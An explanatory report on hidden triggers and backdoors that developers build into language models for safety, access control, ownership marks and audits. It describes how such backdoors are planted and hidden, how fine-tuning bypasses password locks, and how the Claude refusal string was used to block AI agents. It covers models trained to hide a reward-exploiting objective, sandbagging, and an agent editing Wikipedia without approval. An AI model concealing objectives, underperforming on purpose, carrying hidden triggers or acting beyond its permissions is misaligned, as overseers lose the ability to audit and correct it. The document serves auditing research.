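# Governing hidden access mechanisms that developers deliberately build into AI models

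## What is a hidden access mechanism in an AI model?

A hidden access mechanism is a response or extra component that a developer deliberately builds into an AI model without telling ordinary users how to activate it. For example, a secret phrase might make a model refuse dangerous requests or unlock knowledge that it withholds from most customers. Researchers have also proposed using such mechanisms to prove who made a model and to get a model to report its own misconduct to an auditor. Each mechanism has some kind of key, and the person or body able to use it is the key holder. Governing these mechanisms is difficult mostly because outsiders have few ways to tell what a key does or who has used it.

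The proposals mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model consists of code and weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "large tables of numbers". The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer can then train the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, a step that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helps turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and it is also the usual way to plant a hidden behaviour.

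### Tying a behaviour to a trigger

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in rhyme whenever a certain phrase appears, and to answer normally the rest of the time. The fine-tuning examples then come in two kinds: ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and questions containing the phrase with rhyming answers. Since only the phrase separates the two, the training procedure adjusts the weights until the phrase makes the difference. The phrase is now a trigger, and the rhyming is a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears. (In computer security the word "backdoor" tends to suggest an intruder. Here it covers any such behaviour, whoever put it there and for whatever purpose.)

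Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the idea as a formula. Let x be the input, f(x) the model's normal output and U(x) the special output. Then:

- output = U(x), if the trigger is present in x
- output = f(x), otherwise

A function A checks for the trigger T, with A(T, x) = 1 when T is present in x. Li and colleagues measure how often the special output leaks out when nobody has used the trigger, and how often the trigger fails to produce that output.

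The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned learned the check in this formula along with everything else, so it exists only as a pattern somewhere in their weights. The formula is a little misleading because it looks like an if-statement in a computer program, which a programmer could find by searching the code.

The formula also doesn't specify who chose the trigger, who knows about it, or whether U(x) benefits the user, so it fits a criminal's backdoor as well as a safety feature. Li and colleagues argue that intent and governance distinguish the two. That seems right, but users can't observe either. Their paper describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent, yet in its experiments the model owner controls the triggers and end users cannot see them.

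### Why reading the weights does not readily reveal a backdoor

Anyone with a copy of the weights can read every number in them, but there are billions, and no single one encodes a rule like "refuse if you see this phrase". Running the model is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a model with one behaves normally on almost every input. A trigger phrase of ten tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^50 possible forms, so nobody will find it by trying phrases at random. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the real odds are somewhat better than one in 10^50.

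Microsoft has built a scanner that can detect some backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model. These are among the most common deliberate triggers.

Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of model, no scanner could catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which began this line of work, showed how a dishonest trainer can give any machine learning model a backdoor that no efficient test will find from the model's answers alone. For certain training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some mathematical problems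 are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further, with a result that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses an input of n numbers to m. The trainer picks the table in a special way and keeps a secret, z. Adding z to any input x then barely changes the network's output, so the network gives nearly the same output for two inputs it should distinguish. The largest advantage any test could have in telling backdoored networks from honest ones is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

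Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in reasonable time. The backdoored network differs in that its trainer knows how to find them, and an inspector can't tell from the weights what the trainer knows.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove this result only for networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs within a limited range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences by too much, so it does not settle anything about today's language models. Still, it shows that full access to the weights is not always enough, even in principle. They also point out that the secret, z, has an innocent use. The trainer can reveal it as proof of having trained the network, and anybody can check the proof with two queries.

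### Four purposes

Proving authorship is one of four purposes that matter here. The others are enforcing safe behaviour, restricting access and auditing.

A *defensive trigger* switches on a protective behaviour. Companies that run models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data, which can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes that the company mix its own safety examples into the customer's data, each containing a secret prompt. The company then adds the same prompt before every request to the finished model, which restores the safe answers. The prompt has to stay secret because a customer who guessed it could try to break the link between the prompt and the refusals.

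An *elicitation key* unlocks abilities or information that the model otherwise withholds. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that imitate a strong performer when the password is present and a weak one otherwise. The paper uses them as research stand-ins for models with abilities that their developers do not know how to bring out. *SudoLM* (2024) uses the same idea for access control. Authorised users get a key to restricted knowledge in the weights, and everyone else gets answers based on public knowledge.

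An *audit key* lets an auditor make a model report on its own conduct. The clearest example is *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), which trains an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that an operator can switch on and off. The main model answers a user with the adapter off. The operator then switches the adapter on and inserts a trigger string, and the model reviews its answer and ends with a pass or fail verdict. The user never sees the review, and the operator deletes it from the conversation before the main model continues.

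The fourth purpose is the *ownership mark*, a trigger that makes a model give an identifying answer. *EverTracer* (2025) describes such marks in the same conditional form as the formula above, with a set answer to the trigger and a normal response otherwise. A company that suspects a rival of running a copy of its model can send the trigger and check for the set answer. But a match is evidence only if the company fixed its secret beforehand. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains this problem for a scheme that decodes a model's answers into a registered code. A claimant who could choose the secret after questioning the model could relabel the answers to match any code. The paper therefore requires the owner to commit to the secret at registration, a step that no improvement to the model could replace.

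Li and colleagues' benchmark covers safety, access and identity, as well as writing style, but not auditing. This omission matters because auditing raises the custody question most sharply, since the developer builds a mechanism that may turn up evidence against the developer itself.

### A phrase in the weights, or a separate component

The mechanisms also differ in their location. A password or an ownership mark is part of the deployed weights, so it is present in every conversation. Anyone who learns the phrase and can send the model messages can try it.

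Dietz and colleagues' adapter is separate from the weights that produce the normal answers, so while it is off, the persona's suspicion and long-windedness cannot affect those answers. The trigger string is little use without the adapter. When Dietz and colleagues gave their review instructions to a model that other researchers had trained to conceal its misconduct, and left the adapter off, the model admitted nothing. This kind of audit key is much harder to abuse than a leaked phrase, because using it requires the adapter file and the ability to load it into the running model, which means having either a copy of the weights or the cooperation of whoever runs them.

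A separate component may not need to be secret. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained and published a single adapter that makes many fine-tuned versions of one base model describe the behaviours they have picked up. The adapter does much the same job as an audit key, but it is hardly a hidden access mechanism in the sense used here, because everyone can download it. Before anyone sets up elaborate arrangements to protect an audit method, it is therefore worth asking whether the method still works once everyone has it.

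The key holder's control depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. The provider decides which adapters to load and which hidden instructions to add before a request, and can replace the model if a key leaks. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix. Each downloaded copy includes any trigger in the released weights, so a leaked phrase could cause harm through all of them. Users can also fine-tune the model, which may weaken or remove the trigger. A developer who uses a separate adapter instead can withhold it from the release.

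### What falls outside the definition

An attacker's backdoor may work in exactly the same way as a developer's, but the model's developer did not choose to put it there. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek used that text in training its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

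A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance one party's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts foreign states and executives at AI companies among the possible beneficiaries, and treats concealment from operators, auditors and users as essential. The public can at least debate a loyalty that the developer documents openly. IAPS distinguishes secret loyalties from backdoors by saying that a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. But Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places them on a range from a narrow trigger to constant activation, where the model itself judges when to act. A secret loyalty with a narrow trigger is a backdoor, and if a developer planted it, it is also a hidden access mechanism.

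Openly announced customer tiers differ from hidden access mechanisms because the public knows they exist. Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, approved security professionals meet fewer refusals from GPT-5.5. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and released a restricted model, Mythos 5, alongside it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, the two run on the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Someone still decides who gets access to such tiers, but through vetting instead of a secret phrase.

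A shutdown switch stops a model from running. It doesn't need a special response built into the model's weights, and its existence doesn't have to be secret. But whoever controls the switch has a power that others lack, so the question of who should have custody applies here too.

### The questions about custody

That question is an old one in encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right decryption key can read it. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the key to release under set conditions, such as a court order. Exceptional access is the broader term for any built-in way for an authorised outsider, usually the police, to read encrypted data. Governments and cryptographers have argued over both since the 1990s, when the US government promoted an escrow device called the Clipper chip.

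The first question about a hidden access mechanism in an AI model should be whether to build it at all, since any key can leak. If a developer does build one, somebody must hold the key, and the developer, an outside auditor and a government agency would each have different reasons to misuse it. Who knows about the mechanism also matters, because people who have never heard of it can't object to it or ask how often anyone uses it. A developer can tell the public that the mechanism exists while keeping the phrase that activates it secret.

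Then someone has to be able to check on the key holder. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that the US government agencies best placed to test models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. The executive branch therefore has the means and the motive to plant a loyalty of its own, and little reason to look for one. They want Congress to set up an independent technical team outside the executive branch, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use.

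## Which mechanisms have been built, and how reliably do they work?

Researchers have built hidden access mechanisms for all four purposes. Most respond correctly nearly every time when nobody is trying to defeat them, but they become less reliable once someone retrains the model. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models in laboratories. The clearest example in a commercial product is a test input that Anthropic published for programmers, which other people then used to keep Claude away from their web pages.

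### Four mechanisms in four models

The broadest test is *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in March 2026. They took four freely downloadable models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters each, and fine-tuned them for four tasks, one at a time. In the safety task, the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests. In the access task, it makes the model answer medical questions in detail instead of referring the user to a doctor. The other two triggers make the model name its makers or adopt a fixed friendly style. All four triggers go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes and the user doesn't see.

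Li and colleagues report that the special behaviour appeared in an average of 97% of tests with the trigger and in under 2% without it. The sixteen results they list separately average 98.5% with the trigger, so the true figure may be slightly higher. The trigger worked every time in fourteen of the sixteen combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on Google's Gemma-2-9B, where the style trigger worked 94% of the time and the access trigger 82%. Building a mechanism took a few minutes on a single graphics processor, so cost will not limit who can have one.

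They also conclude that the mechanisms leave a model's general abilities intact, but their evidence is fairly weak. On one of their five tests, every version of every model scored 50%, the score expected from guessing between the two possible answers, so the test had almost no chance of detecting damage. On another, which involves classifying text as positive or negative, the Qwen model's score ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which mechanism it contained.

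### What the error rates mean for a lock

The correct trigger opened the access mode on that model 82% of the time, and the mode never opened without the trigger in these tests. A doctor with valid credentials would get a useless answer to nearly one question in five, which is irritating, but these failures don't release restricted information.

Failure is more dangerous with a defensive trigger, because a model that misses the trigger may answer a harmful request. All four of the benchmark's safety triggers worked every time. But in one example that Li and colleagues print, the model goes along with a request for an app to help drivers evade speed cameras when the trigger is absent. An operator who relies on such a mechanism therefore has to add the trigger to every request.

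Ownership marks can still be useful if they often fail to respond, because the owner can ask again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail about 0.6% of the time.

Unfortunately, repetition also helps a thief. If a lock leaks with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is:

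1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of causing a leak, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of causing at least one. None of the benchmark's access locks leaked, but a test with no leaks can't show that the true rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N after N trials without a leak, so even a thousand such trials would be compatible with three leaks per thousand requests. Real attempts are also not independent, because someone trying to get in will learn from each failure, and the benchmark's test questions did not come from people trying to get in.

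### Ownership marks and defensive triggers

Li and colleagues credit Yossi Adi and colleagues (2018) with proposing that the owner of a neural network could plant a backdoor in it as a watermark. Researchers have since adapted this to language models, and according to Li and colleagues, such marks often survive fine-tuning better than watermarks in the text that a model produces. In Li and colleagues' own benchmark, the identity trigger worked every time on all four models, and the backdoor never activated without it. Marking ownership therefore has the best results of the four purposes, though it is also the easiest to achieve.

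*BackdoorAlign*, the defensive trigger from *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, had a harder one. The team played the part of a malicious customer and fine-tuned two models on harmful examples. They then asked each model harmful questions and counted the answers that contained no refusal:

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
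| Before the attack | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With ordinary safety examples mixed in | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With safety examples tied to a secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

With the secret prompt, the Llama model answered harmful questions at almost the same rate as before the attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, still answered nearly three times as many as before the attack, though far fewer than with ordinary safety examples. Counting refusals by keyword is crude, but the conditions ranked in the same order when GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were.

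Two further checks on the Llama model show that the protection requires both the training and the secret prompt. The model trained with the prompt answered 26.2% of the harmful questions when the team left the prompt out. Adding the prompt to a model that had never seen it in training made almost no difference (33.1% against 34.9%). A company that used this method would therefore have a noticeably unsafe model whenever the prompt was missing.

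The team also tried a more realistic attack, in which the customer hides harmful examples among ordinary ones. When the ordinary examples were dialogue summaries, the Llama model answered 72.0% of harmful questions without any defence, 22.6% with ordinary safety examples and 10.6% with the secret prompt. It remained about as good at writing summaries.

### An access lock with one key

*SudoLM* tested access control on three Llama models, using a broad lock on medical questions in general and a narrow lock on facts the team had first taught the models about certain fictitious authors. Users with the key lost little performance. On medical questions, the locked models with the key scored slightly higher than models trained on the same material without a lock.

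The team scored each lock on how often the model correctly answered or refused. The medical lock was right at least 99.7% of the time on all three models, and the lock on questions about authors was right between 94.8% and 98.1% of the time. The second range makes that lock look more effective than it is, because most of the questions in that test were open to everyone. A model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%.

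*SudoLM* does not give the leak rate directly, but its other figures imply one. They fit a test with 3,600 open questions and 400 protected ones, each of which the team asked both with the key and without it. On that basis:

- the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered about 69 of the 400 protected questions without the key, or 17%
- the Llama 3 model answered about 43, or 11%
- the larger Llama 2 model answered about 5, or 1%

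The same calculation for the medical lock gives under 1% for every model. It seems easier to teach a model to refuse a whole subject than to refuse questions about some authors while answering similar questions about others, which is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict access to specific secrets.

These leaks are hard to reconcile with another result in *SudoLM*. The team tried thirty wrong keys on each model, and every model refused every protected question. *SudoLM* concludes that only the exact key works. Thirty keys are too few to establish that, because even if one wrong key in ten worked, there would be a 4% chance that none of the thirty did. The wrong keys were also random, so they had almost nothing in common with the right one. A fairer test would use keys that closely resemble the right one, since Microsoft found that altered versions of a trigger often work.

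The team acknowledges that the design is also limited to one fixed key and two levels of access. If every authorised user holds the same key, its use does not identify who used it, and replacing a leaked key would require more training. An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and check each user's credentials outside it. *SudoLM* objects that an outside filter would have to discard any answer that mixed public and restricted knowledge, so ordinary users would get too many refusals. That is a fair point about convenience, but a conventional login check doesn't depend on what a model has learned, and a provider can cancel one person's account without affecting anyone else's.

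### What retraining does to a lock

A user with a copy of the weights is better off fine-tuning the model than guessing the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* used fine-tuning to recover its models' hidden abilities without the password.

For tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, and on one task, explaining the mistakes in a piece of code, even good examples never brought the model up to the level it reached with the password. Unlocking one ability also tended to unlock others, including some locked with different passwords. If a developer gives each group of customers its own password, the passwords may therefore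 not stop one group from using abilities meant for another once somebody can fine-tune the model.

A developer could use a password to hide a model's full abilities from safety evaluators, which the paper compares to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. An evaluator who can only send questions to a hosted model might see only the weak version, but one who can also fine-tune it has a good chance of finding the strong one. The paper warns that fine-tuning may stop working when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the training examples.

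Li and colleagues studied gentler retraining that doesn't target the mechanism. After planting their triggers, they fine-tuned the models again on either general instructions or computer code. The triggers mostly survived the general instructions, but training on code weakened some of them, and in certain models it weakened the safety triggers more than the others. Affected triggers usually worked less often, without any erratic behaviour. The mechanisms lasted best when the later training left the system prompt unchanged, so Li and colleagues recommend them for settings where the operator controls that prompt. This mostly means hosted models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write their own system prompt.

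*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that some backdoors survived standard safety training, so a developer can't assume that retraining will remove one.

The formula from *Backdoor4Good* suggests how these seemingly contradictory findings fit together. A model with a backdoor gives U(x) when the trigger is present and f(x) otherwise. Retraining a locked model to show its hidden ability without the password changes f(x), which makes the lock useless even if the password still works. Safety training also changes mainly f(x), because its examples hardly ever contain the trigger and so give the model little reason to change U(x). If this is right, retraining is an effective way to bypass a lock but not to remove a hidden behaviour.

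A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. Developers update their models often, and each update could weaken a mechanism without anyone noticing. An auditor who relies on a key would have to check it again after every update, ideally on cases where the right answer is already known.

### Several mechanisms in one model

A product might need an ownership mark, a defensive trigger and an access lock at once. When Li and colleagues put all four of their mechanisms into the same model, the mechanisms worked with little trouble in Llama 3.1 and Qwen models. In Gemma, the safety, identity and style triggers still worked reliably, but the access lock, already the weakest mechanism in the benchmark, responded to its trigger much less often. They conclude that mechanisms can compete inside a model and that a strong one, such as a safety trigger, can override a weaker one. They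 want developers to set explicit priorities among the mechanisms instead of leaving the outcome to training.

The same problem could affect an audit key. If one team at a company plants an audit key and a second team later adds a safety trigger that makes the model refuse more, the trigger might unintentionally suppress the audit report. To an outsider, this accident would look the same as deliberate sabotage. A separate adapter like the one Dietz and colleagues built may be less exposed because it has its own weights, but it still runs on top of a model that keeps changing.

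### A trigger in a commercial product

None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The closest, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is now several generations old. That experiment used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so its result does not suggest that OpenAI itself uses secret prompts in this way. Larger models might learn triggers more reliably or be better at telling near misses from the real key, but tests on small models can't show whether they do. The lack of known secret triggers in commercial products is only weak evidence that none exist, since a company that had one would have little reason to announce it.

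Anthropic did announce one such mechanism, for software testing. Filters called classifiers monitor Claude's answers and can cut one off partway through. The customer's software then receives a signal that Claude has refused, but no message to show the user. Programmers need to check that their software handles this correctly, preferably without writing a dangerous request. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, therefore offered a string of text that reliably triggered a refusal. A copy of the page from September 2025 still includes the string.

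This is a borderline case of a hidden access mechanism. The string was public, although most users of Claude had presumably never heard of it. The documentation also attributes such refusals to the classifiers, so the trigger may never have been in Claude's weights. The case is still useful because it shows what people do with a trigger once it is available to everyone.

The string caused problems because Claude also reads text from strangers. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of his site because he was tired of spam from language models. When he asked Claude what was on a page of the blog, the chat stopped with a notice about safety filters. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* points out that many applications send the whole conversation back to the model at each turn, so one copy of the string would block every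 later answer until somebody deleted it. He also notes that users could add the string, a feature for testing a safety system, to their own messages to stop an automated compliance check from reading them.

The best-known incident took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. An AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, had been editing articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), an editor posted text on a talk page that was meant to stop any bot that ran on Claude.

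Accounts differ on whether the refusal string stopped the agent. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that it didn't. But *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written by the agent, reports that sessions repeatedly ended without an error message when the software fetched the page. According to the post, finding the cause took twelve hours, and the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, then made the software replace the string before Claude could read it. The post is not strong evidence, since the AI that wrote it is an interested party and Jacobs has acknowledged that he may have suggested it write about the affair. Still, both accounts could be true if Gizmodo's describes the agent after the fix.

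Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer mentions it. Anthropic could disable it for everyone only because Claude is a hosted model.

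## What would an audit key add to other ways of auditing a model?

An audit key is worth building only if it helps an auditor find something they would otherwise miss, and auditors already find a good deal with ordinary methods. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. But these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

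A model is harder to audit if it behaves normally most of the time and denies the exceptions when questioned. Evidence so far suggests that an add-on component can get such a model to report those exceptions far more often than questioning does, but there is much less evidence that the component has to be secret.

### A model that hides its motive

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second program that scores the chatbot's answers. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model scores some kinds of answers too highly, the chatbot can learn to exploit the error. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such errors deliberately and not to disclose that it was doing so.

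*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

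Anthropic then held an auditing game, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success on this model in earlier work depended crucially on access to its training data, which contained the documents about the invented study.

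Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test on Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, and published the result. One of the 52 preferences is a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training, so hiding the objective is one way of pursuing it. Before concealment training, the model explained its odd habits when pressed. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even to an automated interrogator that had been given the secret. It also resisted two indirect techniques that the concealment training had not targeted.

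### What the honest persona found

Dietz and colleagues tested Split Personality Training, their adapter with an "honest persona", on this replica. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tasks for the training examples, with one neutral set of instructions and one that nudged the model towards misconduct. Claude then reviewed the model's answers with access to both sets, and the adapter learned to produce such reviews. If Claude had been given only the answers, the adapter could have learned to imitate an outside reader without using the model's internal information about its own conduct. None of the training examples contained the 52 preferences.

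The test used 1,000 to 2,000 answers per condition. Half of them showed one of the preferences and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Affected answers detected | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The test model, reviewing itself | 0% | 100% |
| An unmodified Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The test model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Without the persona, the test model marks every answer as clean, so its perfect score on clean answers doesn't show that it can tell them from affected ones. The unmodified Llama is a more informative comparison. It had no information about the invented study, yet it identified nearly half of the affected answers from their text alone. The persona's advantage over a reader with no inside knowledge is therefore about 50 percentage points. Dietz and colleagues describe the preferences as invisible to outside reviewers, which seems too strong. In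 one example from the replication, an answer about photosynthesis ends by recommending documentaries, which would strike many readers as odd.

Some of that advantage seems to come from knowledge inside the model. The written reviews often identify the preference that the model exploited, and many name the invented Oxford study, which no outside reader could do. Dietz and colleagues also trained a version without any examples about exploiting rewards, and the results hardly changed (96.3% and 95.6%). When they switched on the persona in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, it often listed several, such as a habit of asking for tips in German.

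A separate experiment on a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, gives some reason for caution. Dietz and colleagues paired answers with the wrong instructions and measured how much less accurate the reviews became. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for an adapter trained on Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers. The second adapter could only have learned to use visible cues, so the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. On this rough estimate, about half of the effect came from cues that an outsider could also use.

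The figures in the table also come from whichever wording of the review instruction worked best. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and tried two to four wordings. The wording made almost no difference to the version in the table, but it changed accuracy by up to nine points in versions trained on the test model's own answers.

Another technical limitation is that, in the version in the table, the adapter is active while the model rereads the conversation, so the persona doesn't work from exactly the internal states that produced the answer. Dietz and colleagues built two versions that preserve those states, but both did worse. One detected only 78.0% of affected answers, and the other cleared only 78.0% of clean ones.

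A bigger worry is that researchers constructed the test model. A model that picked up a bad motive by accident might represent it differently, or not as a motive at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that researchers often train test models to say false things without checking that the models believe otherwise, which makes results on lie detection hard to interpret. Most of the seven families of test models they surveyed did poorly on this point. The Llama replica, at least, could state its objective before the concealment training, so it did have something to hide.

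### What an alarm is worth

Half of the answers in the test were affected, but misconduct should be much rarer in real use. Let p be the share of answers that are affected, d the share of those that the persona detects, and f the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here the persona flags 96.6% of affected answers (d) and 4.7% of clean ones (f). Suppose one answer in 100 is affected. Out of 10,000 answers, the persona would flag about 97 of the 100 affected ones and about 465 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 17% of its 562 alarms would be correct, compared with about 95% in the evenly split test. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct.

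An alarm from the unmodified Llama is slightly stronger evidence. It would flag about 46 affected answers and 168 clean ones, so about 22% of its alarms would be correct. The persona finds twice as many affected answers. Its other advantage is that it can name a specific hidden preference for the auditor to check.

Auditors usually care more about the model as a whole than about any one answer, so they can look at the overall rate of alarms. A clean model would set off the alarm on 4.7% of answers, and a model that misbehaved in one answer out of 100 would set it off on 5.6%. A sample of about 5,000 answers should be enough to tell these rates apart. But the auditor would first need to know the false-alarm rate for a clean version of the same model, and an auditor who already had a version known to be clean would have little need for the audit.

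### Asking the model openly

Several other methods train a model to report on itself, but without a secret. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one of them. After the model answers, the operator asks it for a separate report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

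That figure and the honest persona's miss rate of 3.4% seem to measure different things. As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to get the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the automatic tests. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. In the confession, though, the model can show how it cheated, and a judge can easily check this. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty is more likely to be rewarded as long as a true confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

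OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it trained a model with a deliberately weak judge, the main answers increasingly fooled the judge, while the confessions became more accurate.

The argument depends on the judge being able to check the confession. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that when a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. The objection is serious because a model with a hidden motive is likely to report that nothing is wrong. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, which is reassuring about the model but also suggests the tests involved little deliberate concealment.

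Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly in response to the questions people ask but not to those nobody thought to ask. On one test, which checks whether a model underperforms on purpose, the model's confessions also got worse with training. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why, which is what an auditor would most want to know. It gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well to be released.

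In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) use a simpler method. They train a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They report that models that learn this on simple factual questions also become more willing to admit to hidden objectives in quite different settings. A drawback is that the training teaches a model to make mistakes.

Honesty doesn't always carry over so well. Anthropic researchers got models to lie in 12 different settings, then trained them to answer the question "did you lie?". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, which matters because an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't know which kind of lie to expect.

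On the Llama replica, Shenoy and colleagues' openly published introspection adapter brought out 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with two without it. It never revealed the model's underlying aim of pleasing the reward model, though the honest persona often did. Dietz and colleagues trained the persona on the replica itself, while Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on hundreds of other models with the same base. The adapter takes little work to apply to a new model but seems to be less thorough.

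It also has a high false-alarm rate. In *Who does the confessing*, a set of preliminary tests, the adapter misreported almost every time the tester supplied the opening words of its report, even when those words were neutral.

### What deeper access can do

An auditor who can do more than chat with a model has options besides an audit key. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access includes information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied mainly on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues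 argued was not enough.

More recent experiments complicate this argument. *AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All of them were trained not to confess. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access got ten guesses at each model's behaviour, and one of them was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or alter internal states were less successful.

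Shenoy and colleagues later reported 59% for their introspection adapter and 53% for the next-best method, but the best figure in *AuditBench* is only one point below the adapter's.

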